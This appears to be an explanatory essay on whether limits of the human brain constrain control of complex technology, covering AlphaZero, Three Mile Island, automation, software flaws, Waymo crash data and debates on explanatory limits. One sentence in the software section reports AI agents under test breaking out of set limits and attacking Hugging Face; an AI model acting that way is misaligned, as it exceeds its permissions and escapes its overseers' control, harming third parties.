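| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square in the middle of the board. AlphaZero first moved it further along the same diagonal, where Black advanced a pawn to chase it away, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop together worth six. Without the pawn's advance, the sacrifice would have lost. Grandmasters know each part of this plan from other games, but one described the combination as "not natural".

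The improvement is encouraging but not conclusive. Schut and colleagues had no comparison group, and some of the new puzzles may have been easier. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may also have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves in general, although players at this level do that anyway. Results improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The grandmasters were shown only ideas that a weaker program could learn, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people could learn the others.

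### From board games to engineering

People came close to perfect play in checkers, but they are far below the best programs in chess and Go, which they have also studied for centuries. The size of the games can explain only part of this difference. Chess has roughly the square of the number of positions in checkers, and Go has many more still. But four pieces can stand on a chessboard in at most 17 million ways, and Browne still failed to win with a queen against a rook. Players rarely meet that ending, so he had had little reason to practise it. Operators are in a similar position when they face a rare fault, even a simple one.

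Go professionals had the same brains in 2018 as in 2015, so their improvement shows that they had been playing below the bounded optimum. They were full-time experts in a game whose rules are at least 1,400 years old, yet they had missed better methods that people could learn within two years. The remaining gap between professionals and programs may be harder to close, since programs are stronger partly because they calculate more, and people can't learn to calculate that much.

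Machines won't necessarily outperform engineers by as much as they outperform Go players. AlphaGo Zero could practise on millions of games because the rules of Go are fixed and a computer can apply them exactly, but a simulated power station behaves like the real one only as far as the simulation's designers understood the plant. Go players can also see the whole board, while a boiler operator has to infer the water level from a gauge whose reading can be misleading.

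The same differences make it harder for people to learn. A Go player can now find out within seconds how much each move helped or hurt the chance of winning. An engineer who chooses the wrong alloy for a turbine blade may not find out for ten years, or ever, if the blade lasts just long enough. Even before AlphaGo, Go professionals had much better feedback than this engineer, because every game ended with a winner, yet their play hardly improved in 66 years.

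## The record of real technology: accidents and hidden faults

Operators of real technology rarely get feedback as clear as a Go player's, and in an emergency some of it may be wrong. People have faced this problem with power stations, airliners, software and cars. Most of them were trained for the job, unlike the volunteers who ran simulated towns and supply chains.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania cut the flow of emergency cooling water to a leaking reactor. They thought the reactor had too much water, and their mistake destroyed it.

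In this kind of reactor, the water that carries heat away from the core is under such high pressure that it doesn't boil. It heats separate water in the steam generators to make steam for the turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water with steam above it, keeps the pressure steady. The operators had no gauge for the amount of water around the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser.

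Just after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped, and the turbine shut down automatically. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and stopped fission, but radioactive decay still produced about 6% as much heat as fission had. Up to this point, everything had happened as the designers intended. When the pressure fell, the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open.

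| Time | What the operators saw | What they believed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 seconds | The relief valve's light went off | The valve had closed | The valve was stuck open |
| 14 seconds | Emergency feedwater pumps were running | The steam generators were getting water | Two closed valves blocked the flow for eight minutes |
| 1–5 minutes | The pressuriser level rose while the pressure fell | The reactor had too much water | Water was escaping through the relief valve |
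| First two hours | The pipe below the relief valve was very hot | The heat was left over from the valve's brief opening | Hot water was still flowing through the pipe |
| About 1 hour | The main coolant pumps shook violently | The shaking might damage the pumps | The pumps were moving steam as well as water |

The light was misleading because it showed only that the controls had sent the valve a signal to close, as the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found. Two other lights showed that the feedwater valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and the operator missed the other.

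Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding about 3.8 cubic metres of water a minute. The operators had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill up, because that would make the pressure hard to control. They switched off one pump and cut the other to less than 0.4 cubic metres a minute. Soon they were also draining water from the reactor.

About 121 cubic metres of water escaped through the valve in the first 100 minutes, an average of 1.2 a minute. With the pumps at full flow, the reactor would have gained about 2.6 cubic metres a minute. After the operators cut the flow, it lost at least 0.8 cubic metres a minute. The subtraction is the same as in the storage-tank problem, but nobody could see the outflow. The gauge also rose while the system was losing water, because steam bubbles pushed the level up, as they do in the drum of a coal-fired boiler.

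The operators finally closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m. It isn't clear whose idea this was. An engineer from the reactor's manufacturer had asked about the valve by telephone. One operator credited a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but also said the operators had closed it because they couldn't think of anything else to do. They didn't restore a strong flow of cooling water for almost another hour. Engineers discovered in the 1980s that about half of the core had melted, though nearly all the radioactive material stayed inside the building.

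A leak at the top of the pressuriser would have explained the falling pressure, the rising level and the hot pipe. Three clues are within the limit of about four variables that Halford measured, so the diagnosis itself didn't need an exceptional brain. But the operators had to pick these clues out of about 100 alarms that went off within minutes. They had also got used to a hot pipe, because a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident. One procedure required them to close the backup valve if the pipe reached 54 °C, but the pipe was often above 90 °C in normal operation.

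Another crew had diagnosed the same fault in September 1977, when a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse power station in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators there also cut the emergency water, but they recognised the leak and closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Their reactor was running at only 9% of full power, which gave them more time. More than a year before the Three Mile Island accident, an engineer at the manufacturer urged his company to tell operators when to leave the pumps on, but the warning never reached the plant.

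### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019). He argued that accidents are inevitable, or "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an *interactively complex* system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. In a *tightly coupled* system, one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to stop it. *Normal Accidents* describes a dam as tightly coupled, because the failure of one part brings down others. It describes a university as complex but loosely coupled, since someone can replace an absent teacher and the dean can delay a decision. It classes a nuclear power station as both complex and tightly coupled.

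A plant with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts and about 166 million groups of three. Engineers might be able to consider every pair, but they can't study every group of three. Suppose each group of three has a one-in-a-trillion chance per year of failing together and causing a serious accident. A single plant would have such an accident about every 6,000 years, but 400 plants together would have one about every 15 years, even if the operators did everything they were trained to do.

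Perrow also thought that no organisation could be well suited to such a system. Because failures are unpredictable, the people nearest to them need to act on their own judgement. But because any action quickly affects the rest of the plant, someone needs to control everything centrally.

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with few accidents, which they called *high-reliability organisations*. On US Navy aircraft carriers, they found that the crew followed the normal chain of command in quiet periods, but that during fast flight operations authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. This is a good answer to Perrow's point about control, because an organisation can switch between the two arrangements.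 *HRO 7 NAT and HRO* (2020) emphasises mindset and treats Perrow's argument as the main challenge to this research.

A good record can also be partly luck. The US military's handling of nuclear weapons had never led to an accidental nuclear explosion, but when the political scientist Scott Sagan examined it in 1993, he found a long list of near misses. *Beyond Normal Accidents* takes a position between the two schools. It accepts Perrow's account of the difficulties but calls him "unnecessarily pessimistic" about dealing with them.

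Airlines offer a test with far more data. An airliner has many interacting parts, and the crew can't stop it in mid-air to work out a problem. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger boarding a flight had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed in 1968–1977 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022 (MIT News, *Study*). The risk fell 39-fold, or about 7% a year.

Progress may have slowed since then. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate fell by about 5% a year, although IATA counts accidents rather than deaths per boarding. In 2025, 394 people died on board, about twice the five-year average, but two crashes accounted for more than three quarters of the deaths.

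The fall in accident rates doesn't refute Perrow, who claimed that some accidents are inevitable but didn't say how often they must happen. In the example above, making each triple failure 39 times less likely would lengthen the time between accidents from 15 years to nearly 600, but the accidents would still be inevitable in his sense. So we can't use his theory to judge how well people could run a system. The fall supports the high-reliability researchers, but only partly, because Barnett credits collision-avoidance technology as well as training and the work of safety agencies. Airlines also operate almost 40 million flights a year and investigate their accidents, so they have much more experience to learn from than the operators of the world's few hundred nuclear reactors.

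The airline figures also give a reason not to assume that people have reached a task ceiling. Since 1975, people with the same kind of brain have reduced the risk of flying by more than 97%, although an expert at the time could have argued that weather, metal fatigue and human weakness made it nearly irreducible. There is probably still room for improvement, because in 2018–2022 the risk was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the worst records as in those with the best.

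### The ironies of automation

If operators make mistakes, engineers can try to automate their jobs. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why this can make the remaining human work harder. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he couldn't work out how to automate, including dealing with faults he didn't foresee.

The operator then gets little practice. Someone who used to adjust a process smoothly loses the feel for how much to change and when, and may make it swing around its target after taking over. She also knows less about the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to see what the process was doing. An operator taking over from a failing automatic system may have only seconds.

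Watching the automation is no easier. Vigilance experiments had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. If engineers installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator has no good way to check its decisions in real time.

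Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. Suppose a boiler develops a leak that grows by 2% of the feedwater valve's maximum flow every hour. The valve starts 60% open, and an automatic controller opens it further to make up the loss, which keeps the water level steady for 20 hours. By then the valve is fully open, so the level starts to drop and the operator has to deal with a leak equal to 40% of the maximum flow. Someone adjusting the valve by hand would probably have noticed the problem within a few hours.

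In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot switched off. One pilot pulled the nose up until the wings stalled, meaning they no longer produced enough lift. The stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computer rejected it as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the speed reading recovered and the warning started again. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

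In *Touching and pushing the limits of the human brain*, the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene expected people to increasingly see human operators as a nuisance, and thought this was already happening in aviation. That may be right for steady flight, which computers control very well. But it leaves out Bainbridge's point that the most successful automatic systems may need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely have to deal with a fault.

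### How many accidents are due to human error?

People often argue for automation by claiming that human error causes most accidents, and *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* repeats this claim for road traffic. The best-known figure, 94%, comes from a US government survey of crashes in 2005–2007. Investigators assigned each crash one "critical reason", usually the last failure in the chain of events, and in 94% of crashes it was something the driver did or failed to do. The government's summary warned readers not to interpret the critical reason as the cause of the crash.

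The cause that investigators find depends on where they stop. At Three Mile Island, those who stopped in the control room found that the operators had cut off the water. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been minor if they hadn't, but said that "operator error" didn't address the fundamental causes. The misleading light and the poor training were one step further back, and the manufacturer's warning that nobody passed on was a step before that. People were responsible for all of these too. Since people design, build and maintain every machine, an investigator who went back far enough could attribute nearly all accidents to human error.

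The statistic also leaves out the failures that people prevent. Suppose a fleet of machines develops 1,000 dangerous faults in a year. The operators deal with 990 of them and mishandle the other ten, and they cause another 30 accidents through unrelated mistakes. An investigator could truthfully attribute all 40 accidents to human error. But if the owners removed the operators and changed nothing else, there would be 1,000 accidents.

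Such rescues are common in aviation. A 2013 report to the US aviation regulator found that pilots had to deal with an equipment malfunction on about 20% of normal flights. At that rate, pilots would have dealt with malfunctions on nearly 8 million flights in 2025, which had 51 accidents. Most malfunctions are minor, so few of these flights would have crashed without the pilots' intervention. Still, *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes a good case that people's ability to vary what they do is an indispensable asset, and not just a source of error.

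We can't tell from accident statistics how close people come to the best possible performance, because the statistics don't include how often people succeeded or how often the best possible controller would have succeeded in the same situations.

### Flaws hidden in software

Experts can miss flaws for years even in short programs, which should be easier to understand than a reactor because a programmer can read every instruction. One example is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by checking the middle, then the middle of the half that could contain the item, and so on. In 2006 Joshua Bloch reported a flaw in the version he had written for the programming language Java about nine years earlier.

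The program found the middle by adding the positions of the two ends and dividing by two. The largest whole number it could store was 2,147,483,647. If the ends were at positions 1.2 billion and 1.6 billion, the sum was too large and wrapped round to −1,494,967,296. The program halved this, looked for an item at position −747,483,648, and crashed. The computer scientist Jon Bentley had published a version with the same flaw in the 1980s, along with a proof that it was correct. The proof assumed that numbers could be as large as necessary. Programmers knew about the limit on stored numbers, but hardly anyone had a list long enough to reach it.

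In 2025 and 2026, AI systems found many security flaws in widely used programs, including some that human reviewers had missed for more than a decade. Anyone could have read much of this code. The discoveries show that human review had fallen well short of the task ceiling, at least on these programs. Programmers could usually confirm and repair a flaw once they knew where it was, so the discoveries don't show that the flaws were too difficult for people to understand.

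Limited attention is a more likely explanation for many of these flaws. At 200 lines an hour, a typical speed for careful review, one person needs 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to read a million lines. By then, other programmers will have changed much of the code. A flaw may also depend on two lines in distant files that each look correct, and a reviewer may read them months apart. An AI system can read much faster, and its owner can run many copies at once. However, maintainers of free software have received many false reports of flaws from users of AI, and had to spend time checking them.

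Nobody knows how many flaws remain, so the size of the human shortfall is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by having people and an AI system search the same program independently. Suppose people found 50 flaws, the AI found 40, and 10 were on both lists. The AI would then have found a fifth of the flaws people found. If its 40 were also a fifth of all the flaws, the program would have 200, and 120 would still be hidden. The true number would probably be higher, because both would tend to find the easy ones.

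People can also understand the code of an AI system and still fail to predict its behaviour. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of the limits its engineers had set and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Human and automated driving

Driving is one of the few fields where we can compare accident rates under automated and human control, in this case per mile driven. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its mileage, and US law requires it to report crashes.

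The newest peer-reviewed comparison, *Do time of day and day of week matter* by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, covers 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025. It compares Waymo's driving with human driving in the same counties, on the same kinds of days and at the same times. Matching the times matters because Waymo does a lot of its driving late at night, when human drivers crash more often.

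| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 77–88% |
| Airbag deployed | 86% fewer | 80–93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% fewer | 78–100% |

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) puts the reduction at 359 injury crashes. Together with the 82% reduction, this implies that Waymo had about 80 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 440.

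Waymo has an interest in these results, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of driverless crashes and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The whole comparison is based on 64 driverless crashes in about 50 million miles.

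*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. It also had 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern safety aids, so newer cars don't explain the difference.

Empty cars explain some of this advantage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passengers. Among the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, someone was hurt in 28% overall, but in 44% of those where the driverless car had passengers. If the same ratio held in the study by Scanlon and colleagues, and every Waymo had carried passengers, the 82% reduction would shrink to roughly 72%. That would still be a large advantage, and the airbag figure should depend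 less on passengers.

Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison between driverless cars and human drivers. Waymo had driven 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026, and the US average of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles would mean only three or four deaths over that distance. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions other failures that crash counts miss, such as driverless cars passing school buses or blocking emergency vehicles.

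Even so, there is strong evidence that human drivers as a group are well below the physical optimum for driving in these cities. It is weaker evidence about the limits of their brains, because the group includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at their phones. About 30% of US road deaths involve a driver over the legal alcohol limit. A fair comparison would set the bounded optimum against a driver who is sober and always watching the road.

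In 2022, Waymo's own researchers simulated 16 real fatal collisions in Arizona, replacing the driver who had to react to someone else's mistake. A model of a sober, constantly attentive human avoided 10 of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 12.

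## Whether tools, teams and inherited knowledge remove the limits of one brain

None of the drivers in these comparisons could have built a car alone. Around 2009 the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried something much easier, making an electric toaster from raw materials. He took apart one of the cheapest toasters on sale, which had about 400 parts, and tried to copy it. After nine months and more than £1,000, he plugged his toaster into the mains and it burned out within seconds.

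The shop could sell its toaster for about £4 because many people had each done a small part of the work, using methods that earlier generations had developed. Researchers use the term *cumulative culture* for knowledge and techniques that grow over generations beyond what one person could invent. If people can write things down, calculate with machines and share the work, the limits of one brain may matter much less than experiments on individuals suggest.

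### Deutsch's argument for explanatory universality

The physicist David Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, thinks people can in principle understand anything that can be understood. This claim is called *explanatory universality*. He set out most of the argument in an interview with Harris (2016), *Surviving the Cosmos*. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation is a kind of information, and physical objects can process information in only one basic way, which is computation.
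2. A brain is a universal computer. With the right program it can carry out any computation, limited only by its speed and memory.
3. People can add to their speed and memory with writing, language, computers and perhaps one day implants.
4. People already have the kind of program that creates new explanations.
5. Therefore people can understand anything that any other being could understand.

The second premise relies on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that one simple machine can imitate any other computing machine, given the right instructions. Someone with a pencil and enough paper can do the same by following the instructions one step at a time. But someone who takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers would need 1,900 years to do a billion of these multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second.

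In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that some differences in quantity are so vast that we should treat them as differences in kind. He contrasts reading a 400-page book with reading *every possible* 400-page book. A computer could in principle find any mathematical proof that fits into 1,000 binary digits by trying all $2^{1000}$ candidates, but the stars would burn out long before it finished.

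Deutsch accepts that some problems are hopeless in this way. He told Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that we couldn't solve many route-planning problems within the age of the universe. These problems barely weaken his argument, because no other being could solve them by trying every possibility either. His argument is harder to defend for problems that a faster mind could finish in a day but a person couldn't finish in a lifetime. Deutsch answers that people could use whatever technology made the other mind fast.

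He gives Harris the example of an alien whose knowledge takes up a terabyte, which may be more than a human brain can hold, and says that people could enlarge their memories to fit it. But they would also have to take it in. A terabyte is $8\times10^{12}$ bits, so at Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second a person would need about 25,000 years without sleep, or 6,500 years at the 39 bits per second they estimate for speech. An implant that fed knowledge straight into the brain might solve this, but its user would no longer be limited by a brain like ours.

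Nobody has shown that everything has an explanation short enough for a person to learn. Deutsch could reply that good explanations are short, and Newton's law of gravity does fit on one line and cover the orbits of thousands of asteroids. But the chess win that takes 243 moves may have no explanation shorter than a very long list of positions and replies.

### Computing an answer and understanding it

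A person can also carry out a computation without understanding it. Several replies to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post that quotes Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*, made similar points. One reader said that with an infinite notebook and infinite time he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, but that this had little to do with understanding the result. Another objected to Deutsch's use of Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone, arguing that if the pencil is essential, the understanding belongs to Einstein and the pencil together.

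Deutsch distinguishes computing from understanding, so his argument needs the fourth premise. He told Harris that a chimpanzee's brain could probably run a human mind if surgeons could rewire it neuron by neuron. On this view, a chimpanzee already has suitable hardware but still can't explain anything. The universality of computation therefore can't show that people are universal explainers, because that depends on their program. In the book, Deutsch says we have little explanation of how such a program works. He only tentatively assumes that there are no levels above the human one.

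His main argument for the assumption is that if some part of the world made sense only to superhuman beings, believing in it would be like believing in the supernatural. This seems too strong, since prime numbers make no sense to a dog but are not supernatural.

Patel objects that people differ too much for all of them to be universal explainers. He cites a survey in which 21–24% of American adults had literacy too poor for tasks like adding up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch replies that this many people can't all have defective brains, so the difference must lie in what they have learned and what they want to learn. He says that when his own relatives had to emigrate, they quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

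That reply is fair for reading, which schools in some countries have taught to nearly everyone, but less convincing for inventing quantum computing, Patel's other example. When Patel brings up the similar IQ scores of identical twins raised apart, Deutsch suggests that parents may respond to some unidentified trait the twins share. He offers no evidence for this, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because he could accept that people inherit differences in speed and memory and still maintain that they could all eventually reach the same explanations.

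People controlling a machine often don't have time to work out what they could eventually understand. Deutsch thinks that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow if they have the right knowledge. Harris imagines two surgeons on an island where everything is as soft as cheese. They know exactly how to operate on a friend with appendicitis but can't make a scalpel. Deutsch agrees that the friend might die, because the laws of nature restrict what people can do *at a given time and place*. The operators at Three Mile Island had about two hours to find a leak, so it didn't help that they could have understood everything in a month.

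### McGinn's case for cognitive closure

By contrast, the philosopher Colin McGinn thinks people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. In 1989 he defined a mind as *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to grasp it. A dog's mind is closed to prime numbers, and he thinks the human mind is closed to some truths too.

McGinn argues that people understand things by dividing them into basic elements and finding the laws by which these combine. He calls this "Combinatorial Atomism with Lawlike Mappings", or CALM. A clock is easy to understand this way because the movement of its hands follows from the sizes of its gears. He thinks conscious experience doesn't follow from parts of the brain in this way, and that it has a natural explanation which human minds aren't built to grasp.

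Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his argument gives little reason for pessimism about technology. Engineers build machines out of parts, using laws they know, so a CALM mind should be good at understanding power stations and aircraft. These machines are difficult because of the number of parts and interactions.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued more generally that the structure of any finite mind makes some thoughts impossible for it. His argument would apply to a superintelligent machine as much as to a person, so it can't show that people are worse than the best possible mind.

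### Picturing a four-dimensional cube

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) say in *The end of science?* that McGinn confuses two limits. People lack *representational access* to something if they can't develop an accurate theory of it. They lack *imaginative access* if they have the theory but can't grasp it intuitively.

Their example is the tesseract, a cube in four dimensions. Nobody can picture one the way they can picture a box, but its properties are easy to calculate. Moving a square out of its plane produces a cube, and moving a cube in a fourth direction produces a tesseract. The tesseract has the corners of the cube in its first and last positions, so it has 2 × 8 = 16 corners. Its edges are those of the cube in both positions plus one line traced by each corner, so it has 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

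Physicists can predict the results of quantum experiments with extreme accuracy but find the theory hard to make sense of. Boudry and colleagues think practice can reduce this kind of difficulty. Experts often sense that a result is wrong before they can say why, whereas beginners have to trust the mathematics. An engineer may need only the mathematics, since a satellite navigation receiver works whether or not its designer can picture curved space-time.

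Tools greatly extend what people can represent. No scientist could model the climate in her head, but a computer can do the calculations. Riegler (1998), in *The end of science*, calls these calculations "externalized deductions" because they take place outside the scientist's head and are not bound by its limits.

Boudry and colleagues also imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have wrongly concluded that human brains, which evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space-time. People later came to understand it with brains that had hardly changed, which is a good reason not to guess limits from evolution alone. But we can only list the discoveries people have made, so we can't tell from them how many truths we have missed.

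Because people can combine their tools in endless ways, Boudry and colleagues want McGinn's side to show that *no* possible combination would help. That demand is unreasonable, since nobody can examine every future tool. Endless combinations also don't guarantee that people can understand everything, just as the even numbers go on forever without including 3.

They are more cautious about the pace of progress, which they expect to become slower and more expensive but never stop. That seems likely, but a better mind could still get well ahead of people. If each new discovery takes people twice as much work as the one before, a mind that does 1,000 times as much work in a year would be about ten discoveries ahead.

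### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Technology might also improve without anyone understanding it, if people copy what works and keep changes that happen to help. Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. Participants could slide a weight on each of the wheel's four spokes to one of 12 positions, giving $12^4=20{,}736$ possible settings.

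The wheel's speed depended on how close its weights were to the axle and where they put its centre of mass, or balance point. Weights near the axle make a wheel easier to spin, because a weight's resistance to being turned grows with the square of its distance from the axle. A wheel gets a better start if its centre of mass is high and slightly forward.

Derex and colleagues arranged 70 French students in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts at making the wheel faster. Everyone after the first in a chain saw the previous student's last two settings and their results. Students earned more if they and their successor did well. After their attempts, each student saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

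| | First student in chain | Fifth student in chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on last attempt | 123.6 metres per hour | 145.7 metres per hour |
| Understanding, out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The wheels' average time to roll down the track fell from about 29 seconds to 25. The best possible speed was about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed roughly 71% of the speed gap between the first students' wheels and a perfect one. The students' understanding didn't improve measurably, but with 14 chains the experiment couldn't rule out a small change. The 95% interval for the trend runs from a loss of 0.34 points per student to a gain of 0.25, and a gain of that size would add up to one extra correct answer over the whole chain.

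In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory. The wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding rose slightly at most. Of the 56 students who received a theory, 17 read only about the centre of mass, 15 read only about the distance of the weights from the axle, six read about both and 18 read about neither. Those who read about one factor understood it better and the other one worse, apparently because the theory narrowed their search and they stopped trying wheels that would have taught them about the other.

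The students had some idea of what would work, however. Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History praised the experiment in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, but pointed out that imperfect understanding is still understanding. The students avoided settings that would have made the wheel worse in both respects. Each chain had only 25 attempts at a problem with more than 20,000 possible settings, so sensible guesses probably helped a great deal.

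In 2021 François Osiurak and colleagues cast more doubt on the finding when they repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase as the wheel got faster. Evidence from a real technology falls between these two results. The same year, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood reported that Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania understood some of the mechanical trade-offs in their bows but not others.

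So groups can probably improve a simple device faster than they can understand it, although understanding may help. The wheel was unusually easy to improve by trial and error, because every attempt took half a minute, cost nothing and gave a reliable result. Engineers can't test 25 designs for a reactor's emergency cooling this way, because each real trial would risk melting the core.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

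People who can use a device often believe they understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and locks. After writing out, step by step, how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

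The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures such as recipes, and the plots of films. People can easily check whether they know a capital city, but an explanation has many levels, and it is easy to think you know them all when you know only the top one. The illusion was strongest for devices with visible parts. People can work out some of what a mechanism does by looking at it, and they seem to mistake this for knowledge they have in memory. An operator watching a tidy diagram of a boiler on a screen may make the same mistake.

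Ratings measure how confident people are in their knowledge, but other experiments have found that the knowledge is missing too. In 2006 Rebecca Lawson asked people to complete or choose drawings of a bicycle. Many, including some cyclists, made serious mistakes, such as running the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer.

Most people could learn how a zip works in a few minutes, but they don't bother because they can use one without knowing. Their ignorance therefore doesn't show that zips and bicycles are too complex for anyone to understand. Not learning is a sensible way for an individual to save effort, but it is riskier in a team, because each member may assume that somebody else understands a part that nobody does.

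### Spreading the thinking around

Helena Miton of Stanford and Joshua Jackson of the University of Chicago argue that complex technology could develop only because people found ways to move some of the thinking out of individual heads. Their account, described in *How Technology Can Evolve Without Overwhelming Our Brainpower* (Harrison, 2025), begins with the crash of Boeing's new bomber, the Flying Fortress, at a US Army flying competition in October 1935. The aircraft climbed 300 metres, stalled and fell, killing the pilot and another crew member. The pilot was very experienced and the aircraft had no mechanical fault, but the crew had forgotten to release a lock that held some of the control surfaces still while the plane was on the ground.

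Releasing a lock is easy, but it is hard to remember every such step on every flight. If a flight has 50 essential steps and a pilot remembers each one 99.5% of the time, he will miss at least one on 22% of flights. If a checklist raises his reliability on each step to 99.99%, he will miss at least one on only 0.5% of flights. After the Army introduced checklists, its pilots flew the bomber 1.8 million miles without an accident. Nobody ran a comparison without checklists, so training and caution after the crash may partly explain this record.

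The Jacquard loom of the early 19th century used holes in punched cards to control which threads it lifted, so weavers no longer had to memorise a pattern. One person designed the pattern, another cut the cards and a third ran the loom. Miton and Jackson also include ways of giving people less information, such as many airlines' bans on unnecessary conversation in the cockpit during landing, and simple car controls that hide most of what the engine is doing.

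They think this works in both directions. Complex aircraft made checklists necessary, and checklists made flying safer, which encouraged people to invest in still more complex aircraft. The drawback is that simple controls widen the gap between using a machine and understanding it. Miton considers this drawback worth accepting, and for a car it surely is. A driver can call a mechanic when the car breaks down, but an operator whose display hides the cause of a fault may have to deal with it alone.

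*Growing Technological Opacity and the Social Brain*, a 2026 framework, distinguishes the "technical brain", the networks people use to reason about tools and mechanisms, from the "social brain", the networks they use to understand other people. It proposes that as technology becomes more complex, it increasingly engages the social brain as well as the technical brain, because people have to learn techniques from each other and rely on experts such as mechanics, and they sometimes treat machines as if they had intentions.

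According to the framework, uncertainty about causes is one of the things that makes people switch from technical to social thinking, and expertise affects which they use. When a pump keeps switching itself off, an engineer who knows the pump thinks about pressures and valves. A colleague who doesn't may ask her what to do, or may decide that the pump "wants" to protect itself and look for what is threatening it. The framework fits the finding that small children outdo apes mainly at learning from others, but it is a proposal built on earlier brain research and doesn't show that teams which are better at social thinking run machines better.

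### Who understands the whole system?

A group can succeed with a system in three ways that are easy to confuse. It can *control* the system, as the students controlled the wheel. It can have a member who understands each part. Or it can have one member who understands the whole. If $U(m,p)$ means that member $m$ understands part $p$, the last two are

$$\forall p\;\exists m\;U(m,p)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exists m\;\forall p\;U(m,p).$$

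The left-hand formula means that each part is understood by somebody, and the right-hand one means that at least one person understands all the parts. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists detected in 2012 with an enormous accelerator. They say the scientific community understands it collectively.

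A group working on complex technology has to understand how the parts affect each other as well as the parts themselves, and its members have to pass on what they know about those connections. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software gave the effect of the thrusters in pound-seconds, while another team's software expected newton-seconds. The numbers were wrong by a factor of about 4.45, and the spacecraft flew too close to Mars. Both teams understood their own software, and any of their engineers could have converted the units.

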